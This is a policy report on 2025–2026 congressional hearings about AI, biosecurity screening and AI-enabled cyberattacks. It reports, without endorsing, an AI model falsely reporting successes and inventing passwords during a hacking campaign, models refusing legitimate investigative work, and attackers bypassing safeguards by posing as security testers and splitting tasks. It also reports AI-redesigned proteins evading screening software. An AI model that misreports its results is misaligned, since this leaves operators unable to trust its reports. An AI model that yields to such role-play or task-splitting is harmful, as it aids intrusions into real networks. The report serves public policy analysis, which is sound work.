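Companies make DNA to order for laboratories around the world. An attacker who has learned from a chatbot what to build may still need to buy genetic material, so the seller has a chance to stop the attack before anything is built. To screen an order, the seller usually checks that the customer has a legitimate research purpose and compares the order with known genetic sequences of pathogens and toxins. Most orders involve nothing dangerous, so screening places a limited burden on ordinary research.

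No law requires American companies to screen DNA orders. DNA makers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, and by December 2025 more than 30 leading providers had committed to screening. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework directing federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. Trump's May 2025 order called for an enforceable replacement within 90 days and a legislative proposal to cover buyers without federal funding. The replacement had not been issued when Pannu testified seven months later, and she said the delay had left the industry without clear rules.

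AI may make dangerous proteins harder for screening software to detect. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. The team helped produce a software update that caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can improve as AI advances, but only if companies keep updating it. It also cannot stop a person who gets a pathogen from nature or a laboratory, so it does not replace safeguards on AI models.

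The bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would require companies that sell genetic products to meet safety standards. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that it would reduce the risk of biological weapons and let American innovation flourish. A narrower House bill, H.R. 3029, would direct NIST to do research for technical screening standards and to convene companies, universities and customers to set priorities, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

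*Risky Business*, a paper from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, called for enforceable screening standards for DNA sellers and at least $8 million a year for CAISI to work on safeguards for AI in biology. It noted that Trump's own AI Action Plan had judged voluntary measures insufficient for those sellers. His administration resisted the same argument when it was applied to AI developers.

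### The September 2026 hearing and the race with China

A week before the Science subcommittee met, McCormick and Brian Babin, the full committee's chairman, asked three federal research agencies what further powers or resources they needed. The House Science Committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* quotes the two chairmen as writing that the United States had to lead in biotechnology "while strengthening safeguards against harm caused by negligent or malicious actors". They also cited a congressional commission's warning that the country could fall behind without a national strategy. In his press release after the hearing, which Targeted News Service carried, McCormick referred to a "Race with China for Global Leadership".

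The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) lists three witnesses: Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank; Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution at Stanford; and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. Two of them had already publicly supported screening DNA orders. Gronvall backed a 2022 California bill that would have required DNA companies to do so, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center Senior Scholar Dr. Gigi Gronvall Testifies at California State Assembly* (2022). Franz (2026) wrote in February, in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, that economic interests, security interests and industry expertise all favored screening.

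Concern about China's biotechnology sector has a factual basis. In July 2026 Thomas Bollyky of the Council on Foreign Relations told another Energy and Commerce subcommittee that the United States made nearly all of its own amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, as recently as 2008. Now 92 percent of the key ingredients come from China. In *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) said the same shift was happening in clinical trials.

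Little of this shows that biosecurity rules would make the United States lose its lead. Bollyky blamed permissive American import rules, weaker environmental standards in China, cheap inputs and the scale of Chinese production. For clinical trials, he pointed to a 2008 decision to accept more foreign data and to China's reforms of its own system. The United States had no mandatory DNA screening or safety rules for biological models when it lost this ground. His account does suggest that companies may move research to countries where regulation makes it easier, and a slow approval system for biological models could have that effect.

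DNA screening creates a more specific competitive risk, because a customer who dislikes the checks might order from a foreign company that does none. Pannu proposed tying screening to American research funding, so that foreign sellers would have to meet the same standard to reach a lucrative market. This would work for American buyers with federal grants. But a laboratory abroad with no American funding could still buy from a company that doesn't screen, so full protection would require other countries to adopt similar rules.

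### Why DNA rules met less resistance than model rules

Many of the companies that mandatory screening would apply to asked for it. Signatories of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* include Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, and Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies. A company that already screens pays for checks that a cheaper competitor can skip, and a universal rule would remove that disadvantage. People from OpenAI and its foundation also signed. The rule would cost an AI developer almost nothing and might reduce the pressure for limits on its models.

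DNA screening is also easier to define. A seller checks one order and one customer with a method the industry has used for years. A model developer would have to predict what millions of people might do with a general-purpose system, and experts still disagree about the tests. Wrongly stopping a DNA order delays one project, but wrongly stopping a model delays every user, so members can more easily picture China pulling ahead.

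Concern about biological weapons did not necessarily lead a member to favor rules for AI. Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, supported the ten-year halt to state AI laws in May 2025. In October 2026 he warned that federal agencies had sold surplus laboratory equipment to apparent resellers, even though it was under export controls because of its possible malicious uses. He feared that "lone wolf bad actors" or hostile states could have acquired it, according to the committee's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*.

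Supporters of the screening bill also presented it as a way to compete. At an Energy and Commerce hearing in mid-2026, Craig Goldman, a Texas Republican, asked how government could speed up American biomanufacturing without stifling private companies. The bills he mentioned included the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would also have the Commerce Department study weaknesses in the industry's supply chain. Dr. Isler, a witness, called promoting innovation and protecting citizens "two sides of the same coin", according to EIN Presswire's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness, Supply Chains*.

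Members of the House's biotechnology caucus named AI-enabled gene synthesis as a priority but said they would not push new legislation before the end of 2026, according to a preview of the September hearing by the news service Legis1. The competition argument cannot explain much of that delay, because opposition was weak and the White House, leading DNA companies and members of both parties had all said that screening should be mandatory.

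## The House hearings on AI and cyberattacks, 2025 and 2026

On December 17, 2025, the same day Pannu testified about biological weapons, two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee heard about spying that hackers had already done with AI. Logan Graham of Anthropic described a real campaign in which the attackers had used his company's model, whereas the biosecurity evidence had come mostly from tests and trials.

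The December hearing covered quantum computing and cloud services as well as AI. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, held a second hearing, mainly about AI, on June 4, 2026. Witnesses at both hearings testified under oath. Much of the June discussion was about who should get the most capable models first and what role the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) should play. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies, hospitals, power plants and water systems defend their networks. It is separate from CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

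### The espionage campaign of 2025

Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. He told the subcommittees that in mid-September 2025 the company had detected a group using Claude to break into computer networks, and that it believed the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group. According to his fullest account, in the House Homeland Security Committee's printed record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), people chose the targets, and Claude then scouted several networks at once, searched them for weaknesses, tried to get in, and sorted whatever it took by its value to the spies. The group targeted about 30 foreign governments and global companies. Most of the attempts failed, but a handful succeeded.

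Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that one person using Claude could match a team of ten. No government official testified to confirm either figure. Anthropic blamed China because of the network the group used to hide itself, its choice of targets, and its working hours, which fit Chinese lunch breaks and holidays.

During the campaign, Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported a success that had not happened, so the operators had to check its results. It also needed a person's approval before it attacked a network, used stolen passwords or removed data. AI made the spying faster and let the group attack more targets, but security specialists had seen all of the techniques before.

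Some members claimed more than this evidence showed. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the other subcommittee, said such attacks now needed "little to no human interaction". Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called this one the first known AI-powered attack by China "against our country", but Graham did not say whether any of the global companies were American.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and splitting the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

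### What attackers could do by June 2026

Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, described a more worrying use of AI at the June hearing. She testified that criminals had used a model to help find a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and to build an exploit, a tool that takes advantage of it (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). Such a flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google worked with the maker to fix the flaw before they could.

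This was the only confirmed case Google had found. Joyce inferred that governments were doing similar research, and she expected that attackers were already using other exploits of this kind. Both claims are plausible but unconfirmed. Google had seen a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyze exploits, and a group with suspected links to China use AI agents to probe Asian technology companies.

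Joyce also said attackers do not always need the newest model. Some had paired weaker models with software that directs the models step by step, and criminals could buy ways around a model's safeguards for as little as $99 a month.

Chris Meserole argued that none of it should have surprised anyone. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024 an AI system found and fixed a flaw in a widely used database during a government contest. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used AI to find 15 unknown flaws in publicly available software, and a Google system found about 20 more that summer. Researchers also forecast in early 2025 that the best models would score 87 percent on a software engineering test a year later. Leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93 percent for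 Mythos, the model it restricted in April.

Meserole concluded that policymakers should expect more of the same and plan for it. But a test of software engineering is only indirect evidence about hacking, and some direct evidence seems to show a less steady trend. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor and once worked at CISA, told the hearing that Mozilla had fixed 22 flaws in its Firefox browser that an earlier Claude model found, and then 271 that it credited to Mythos. The maintainers of Curl, another widely used program, reported that Mythos had found only one new flaw. Cable called the evidence mixed and did not know whether each new model would keep finding many more flaws or whether the number would level off.

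### Why timing and access matter more than a ban

Magaziner suggested in December that a model should raise an alarm whenever someone asks it to find weaknesses in a network. But a hospital's own security staff need to make the same request. Graham called this one of the key issues in cybersecurity. The ability to find weaknesses is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers, and a model often cannot distinguish between their requests.

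A ban on models that find flaws would therefore take a tool away from defenders, while attackers could turn to foreign or downloadable models. The flaws would remain, and defenders would still need to find and fix each one before an attacker exploits it.

Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, gave the December hearing an example of AI helping defenders. A Google system called Big Sleep found a flaw that attackers already knew about and intended to use, and Google reported it in time for a fix. Another Google tool, CodeMender, writes fixes itself. Hansen said attackers had always had an advantage because they need only one opening, while defenders have to protect everything at all times. He thought AI could reverse this, because there are far more defenders than attackers and software can check systems that people never get round to checking. Google sells security services, so it gains if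 others agree, but Big Sleep's discovery was a concrete result.

Repairing flaws is the weak point in cyberdefense. Michael Coates, an investor in security companies and former head of security at Twitter, cited a Verizon report that found organizations fully fixed only about 54 percent of flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can begin mass attacks on the flaws in CISA's catalog of known threats in a median of five days.

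Cable gave a starker figure for flaws found by AI in written testimony that the committee published with Joyce's. He said that Anthropic had used Mythos to find and report more than 1,500 flaws, and that only 6 percent, or roughly 90, had been fixed by May 22, 2026. The share was low partly because the reports were recent, since Anthropic had announced the model on April 7. Even so, it shows that flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed. A fix also protects only those who install it, and many public bodies and utilities are slow to do so.

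Cable added that AI now writes a great deal of new software and introduces flaws into it. In his company's data, 13 percent of the code changes that AI agents made contained a security flaw. He told members that even the best models introduce such flaws about a third of the time. In writing, he said more carefully that about a third of these models' code had security or correctness problems. Correctness problems include ordinary bugs, which may not help an attacker.

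He proposed preventing whole types of software flaws instead of fixing them one at a time. Programmers can use languages that rule out common memory errors, and AI can rewrite old code in those languages far more cheaply than people can. He said his customers had cut flaws by 60 percent by giving coding agents security instructions at the planning stage. Corridor sells that service, so the figure needs an outside check. He also wanted Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to repair open-source software, which anyone can use but which often has few maintainers.

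### What members did not know how to regulate

In December, Brecheen said many members "feel really unqualified to be in these discussions". Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, told the witnesses that Congress would not be able to regulate AI because "it is too fast". He also made the competition argument, saying that if the United States slowed down, everyone else would keep going and the country would end up in last place.

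Magaziner wanted a national baseline and asked what regulation would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate guardrails. Hansen described Google's voluntary security framework and an industry coalition that shares such methods, but nobody named a rule. When LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the risks of leaving AI unregulated, Coates said he wanted clear rules and openness from developers, but warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold companies back.

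Luttrell had a point about speed, since a law that listed particular hacking techniques would soon be out of date. But Congress can assign the testing to an agency and let it update the tests. Graham proposed something similar when he asked Congress to make CAISI permanent so that it could keep measuring what new models can do. He also wanted the largest developers to disclose how they test for national security risks, and said CAISI's voluntary tests let Anthropic launch its models faster and with more confidence. The tests he described, like those Clark described in June, could not block a release.

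He also asked for better ways for AI companies and government to share warnings, and for defenders to get capable models. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on January 30, 2026. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to extend it for ten years. Hansen and Coates supported a long extension.

### China as attacker and as competitor

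Graham used the espionage campaign to argue for keeping America's lead in AI. He said the group had used an American model because American models were the best, so Anthropic was able to see what it was doing and stop it. He wrote that "we simply won't see the attacks coming" if China gets enough advanced chips to train equally good models, because it could then attack without going through an American company.

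Thanedar and Magaziner used this to criticize Trump, who had just agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Magaziner invited anyone in the room to defend the sale, and none of the witnesses did.

Graham's argument weakens as other countries catch up, because attackers will need American models less. In June Meserole said that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American abilities but now took about four to six, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026). He linked the change partly to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Cable put the best Chinese open-weight models three to six months behind.

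Ogles described both of China's roles in his opening statement (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He asked members to imagine Chinese hackers, already inside American power and water systems, with a model that finds flaws faster than any human team. He also feared that developers around the world would come to depend on the models that Chinese companies give away, which are cheap to run and good enough for most work.

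There is some evidence that this dependence could be a security risk. At the December hearing, Coates cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. He thought this might be an unintended effect of training. A company that builds on the model would have trouble noticing the problem, whether or not it was intended.

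Joyce told Vince Fong, a California Republican, "I don't think there's a prize for second place in the AI race". She said the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had placed itself inside American infrastructure to prepare for a possible attack, not to gather information. She thought America could not tolerate the leverage China would gain if it also led in AI.

Fear of Chinese hackers is a reason to keep a powerful model under its developer's control, but fear of Chinese competition is a reason to release good American open-weight models, which anyone can download, as Ogles and Cable both wanted. Cable said those models should have safeguards, but Ogles had warned that an adversary could copy an American model and remove its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the adversary would not need to copy it first. Cable accepted that open-weight models would spread whatever Congress did. He thought it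 was generally futile to restrict what models can do and better to make software harder to attack.

### Early access for defenders

Controlled early access, in which a developer lets selected defenders use a finished model before everyone else, appealed to members who worried about attacks but did not want to slow development. Ogles noted that about 50 large companies had received the most advanced model so that they could fix their systems first. Two days before the hearing, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for the government to get early access too, and Ogles said Trump was right to act.

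Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the full committee, had watched Anthropic demonstrate Mythos in May. By his account, the company told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty its accounts. The model did so, and could then also fix the weakness. He said people could not keep defending at human speed against attacks at computer speed. "I don't think we should slow down," he said, but he wanted guardrails and a government role in testing, according to a committee release on EIN Presswire. He also supported federal preemption of state laws.

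The benefit of early access depends on how long it lasts and who gets it. If foreign developers catch up in four to six months, holding back a model gives defenders at most about that long, and judging by the repair figures, many would probably not finish in time. A large bank can put a team to work on the results, but a small water utility may have nobody to do it. Meserole said such operators were now at greater risk because automation makes them worth attacking.

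Magaziner doubted that a voluntary arrangement was enough. According to Legis1, he said banks had told him privately that Anthropic's model had found thousands of unknown weaknesses in their computer systems. He asked what would stop a developer from offering such a model to the highest bidder, and raised the possibility of a law requiring models to be vetted. Cable replied that open-weight models were only a few months behind. That limits what a mandatory rule on American companies could achieve, but the rule would still have some use, because early access also gives defenders only about a few months.

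The law firm Pillsbury, summarizing the hearing, found that both parties were concerned but had different priorities. Republicans stressed competition with China and wanted to avoid rules that could slow innovation. Democrats asked about mandatory guardrails, privacy and state laws. The difference persisted into December. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signaled they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws.

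### Guariglia's civil liberties objections

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was the Democrats' witness in June, but he argued that companies should be free to release new models without the government's permission. His main worry was how the government would use AI.

Tracking a person used to take a lot of work, he said, and that protected everyone else. AI removes much of the work. A model could combine browsing records, social media posts and phone locations to infer which mosque someone attends, without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime. He wanted Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and to reform Section 702, a foreign surveillance law under which agencies also end up collecting Americans' messages.

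Guariglia also objected to the secret stockpiling of software flaws. Intelligence agencies use flaws to spy, so they have a reason not to report them. The National Security Agency kept one exploit, EternalBlue, for its own use, and hostile states and criminals later obtained and used it. As AI makes flaws easier to find, he argued, others will find the same ones more often, so there will be less to gain from keeping a flaw secret and more from fixing it promptly. This follows from the dual-use problem, which also affects early access, because an agency that sees a new model first could use it to collect flaws instead of closing them.

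He also told members that early access could create a "tiered regime" in which companies on good terms with the administration get the best defensive tools. He urged them to be as suspicious of American models as of Chinese ones as long as privacy law was weak.

His case against limits on releases is less convincing. He wrote that better security in government systems could deal effectively with the new risks. But private companies run many of the systems at risk, and Cable's figure shows how slowly software makers fix known flaws. Better computer security also would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, a danger Ogles had raised that morning.

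Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked Guariglia who would be legally responsible if an AI agent running a city's water system made a catastrophic mistake. "I don't know who's responsible under current law," he said. Ramirez also opposed federal action that would weaken state AI laws before Congress had passed real protections of its own.

### The argument over CISA's staff

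Ogles said a central question for his subcommittee would be how CISA turns early access to models into practical advice and repairs for operators of critical infrastructure. The agency already publishes a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use. If it could study a new model once and then warn thousands of utilities, operators who could never get early access themselves would still benefit from it.

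CISA was shrinking at the same time. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the full committee's senior Democrat, said in December that it had lost hundreds of employees that year. By June the total was over 1,000, according to his *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson* (2026). He also asked why Trump's order put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software flaws when CISA had the expertise and industry relationships.

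Some Republicans agreed about the cuts. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who chairs the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber issues, said the administration had weakened CISA and that Congress should be expanding it, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. But on June 3, the day before Ogles's hearing, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told the full committee that the department was aiming for 2,800 employees at CISA. The administration had proposed more than $700 million in further cuts, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*.

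No witness at either hearing measured how much the staff losses had weakened security. One exchange in December was a small sign that the agency was not prominent in AI companies' dealings with government. Brecheen asked Graham which part of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with Anthropic, and Graham could not name one, though he is a researcher and offered to find out.

ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills introduced in November 2026 to expand CISA's work on AI. One would have CISA help federal agencies track the AI agents on their networks, restrict what each agent can reach and shut it off if necessary. Another would create a board at CISA to investigate major incidents, with no power to make or enforce rules. A third would write into law the department's role in protecting the information technology industry. The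 fourth would start a pilot program to recruit AI specialists, a modest response to the loss of 1,000 people. None of the bills would limit what a developer can release, so they avoid the competition argument almost entirely.

Thompson had asked to question CISA officials in public, because Congress cannot oversee an agency by hearing only from companies and advocates. The subcommittee scheduled its next hearing on frontier AI for December 10, 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* notice lists four witnesses from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, and none from CISA.

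## What intelligence and defence officials have told Congress

Companies and outside specialists gave most of the testimony on AI and cyberattacks. In 2026, serving intelligence and defense officials often discussed the most capable models outside hearings, at conferences or in private meetings with members of Congress, where they were not under oath. One of the year's most widely repeated official assessments became public only because a senator described what a general had told him.

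### Mythos and Warner's claim

When Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, it gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. Within two weeks the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks to spy on communications and helps protect classified networks, was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had moved in February to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to relax its limits on some military uses. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that by late April CAISI also had access, but CISA, which helps hospitals and water systems defend their networks, still did not.

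At a Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy on June 11, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, brought up the NSA's experience with the model. Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had reported that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary testing by a less ethical chief executive. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three research institutes, so none of them could speak for the NSA.

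On June 23 an unnamed US official confirmed part of the account to AP. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to work out how to use it to break in, and may then meet other defenses.

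Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner's remark in an article. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reported that Joshi later wrote that it would be a mistake to read the remark literally, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Joshi also wrote that a US official had said Warner misunderstood Rudd, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP.

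Good evidence supports the claim that an authorized test took place and that the model found flaws quickly. The government has not said publicly how many systems the testers tried, how serious the flaws were, how much help the model had or whether it gained access to any of the systems. Some social media posts wrongly said that the NSA had confirmed a breach. The claim concerned a test, and the agency had made no statement.

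Warner's case for mandatory testing requires only the weaker version of his claim. If a model can find flaws in classified networks within hours, the government has good reason to examine it before criminals can use it. But the missing details would help members of Congress decide whether a brief review of each model is enough or whether officials need the power to block a release.

More than 100 cybersecurity specialists from companies including Adobe and Nvidia wrote to the administration in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and building exploits but "not uniquely good". If they were right, a testing rule would have to cover every developer with a comparable model.

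### The order of June 2026

Trump had already approved a voluntary form of testing. He was due to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but called it off because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* also links the withdrawal to concern about American competitiveness. He signed a revised order on June 2.

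The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA consults several other offices and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. That part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit.

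Because the tests cover only cyber abilities, the order does little about the biological risks that Pannu described to the House in 2025, or about loss of control. CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, has a wider remit. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards removed so its staff can look for national security risks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. But the order gave the NSA the central decision and only required officials to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits.

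A practical reason for that choice is that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, without outside validation. The offices the director must consult are all in the executive branch, so they do not provide the independent check the federation wants.

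A secret threshold also makes the voluntary program harder to refuse. A developer has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. A company that sells to federal agencies, or fears export controls, may not feel free to refuse.

Even so, the order's 30-day wait is short compared with the four to six months that foreign developers needed to match American models, according to Meserole's June testimony. A developer can also continue its research while officials examine a finished model.

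The White House completed the voluntary framework by its early August deadline. But it did not say publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Straits Times reported in September that industry observers doubted the review would have much force.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, was clearer about what his agency wanted. "We want access to all the models," he told a conference in Maryland, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies or say whether any had shown the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it against classified networks, and each would give the agency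 a very different amount of control.

The White House told developers that the program would not include open-weight models, although a company cannot withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it. As a result, the government might not examine an American open-weight model with strong hacking abilities until it was public.

### Eighteen days of export restrictions

The administration also showed in June that it could stop a model without a licensing law. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its more powerful Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours. Straight Arrow reported that the order was the first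 time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model.

Officials cited an undisclosed national security concern. They later described it as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which Warner and four other Democratic senators sent to the administration on August 3. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the restrictions. After private negotiations, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

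The directive was meant to protect national security, but it forced Anthropic to pull back Mythos 5, and some analysts at the NSA, which protects classified networks, lost access as well. An official told Joshi that the agency's red teams, which test networks by attacking them, had been allowed to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. Defense One reported that the NSA may still have had earlier versions under other arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's leading bodies for testing advanced models, also lost access.

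Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety rule, which would address what the model can do regardless of who uses it. As written, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. It stopped domestic use only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

The five senators also used competition with China to argue against unpredictable government action. They wrote that customers and allies who cannot tell whether an American model will be available next month may choose a Chinese one, and that developers may delay releases or move money away from frontier work. They wanted Congress to set a public framework in law. In the meantime, they asked which agencies made these decisions, under what legal authority, and how a company could present evidence or appeal.

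The senators' reasoning is sound, because a business can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an order that takes effect without warning, but their evidence is weaker. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the June 12 directive, but this reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether any customer switched. Their better example was from July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test. The senators wrote that the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing to help. However, those refusals came from the models' safeguards, and the senators only suggested that fear of the government might lead companies to make safeguards too strict.

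### Foreign spying on AI companies

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee considered the risk that a foreign state could steal American AI technology. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the committee US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Former officials can criticize their old agencies more freely than serving ones, but they may no longer see current intelligence.

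David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also testified to the committee about AI and counterintelligence, the work of stopping foreign spies. His written testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, opens with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which Chinese attack drones rise from trucks and warehouses beside American bomber bases. The scenario shows how broadly he sees the threat, but it is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model.

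Saunders had given the Senate more specific evidence of weak security in 2024, when he said that hundreds of OpenAI employees could have taken its most advanced models.

Giving the government early access to an unreleased model creates a security problem, since every additional copy is another target. The June order calls for protections against cyberattacks and disloyal insiders when a developer shares a model, but leaves the details to the framework that the White House has not published.

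### How officials reason about frontier AI

Serving officials have mostly treated powerful AI as something the state should see early, use itself and keep from its rivals. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, told an industry breakfast on May 14 that Mythos was "a watershed moment" and would bring "revolutionary warfare". He thought the United States had an advantage because its companies led in developing such models. At the same event, Nick Polk of the White House budget office warned that adversaries might eventually use similar models, MeriTalk reported. But he said attackers still have to get into a network first, so ordinary measures such as checking users' identities remain important.

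Rudd set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force to put commercial models on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The New York Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks. The agency was also studying how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, cared more about having the right tool than about where a model came from, and wanted systems that could run any model his operators needed, even "an open-source made-in-China model".

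Some of this reasoning supports binding rules on testing and security. As Warner argued, the government can be certain of seeing a dangerous model first only if developers have to show it. The government also depends on companies to protect their models from theft, and a company may spend less on security than would be best for the country, because it would bear only part of the harm from a theft.

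Private arrangements can also replace such rules. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration had rejected or pulled back several models, a practice VandeHei compared to "a secret regulatory regime".

VandeHei's main example was encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It is unclear whether all three did. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said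 the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards.

Secrecy probably helped in that case because it gave the government time to prepare guidance before criminals knew where to look. A public hearing in July might have started a search for the same weaknesses. VandeHei called the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

Private control is harder to justify as a general way to govern frontier AI. A company has no published standard to meet, and Congress cannot easily tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The next administration could drop the practice without a vote. The NSA also has a conflict of interest like the one Guariglia described in June, because it wants to use the hacking abilities it is assessing.

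VandeHei's account also weakens the competition argument as Trump and Johnson have made it. If officials have held back several models, they evidently believe the country can accept some delay when a danger is serious enough. They could reply that stopping a few models case by case slows AI development less than a law that delays all of them. That may be true, but a law could also exempt most models, and nobody outside government can compare the two approaches while the number and length of the delays are secret.

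### When the evidence is classified

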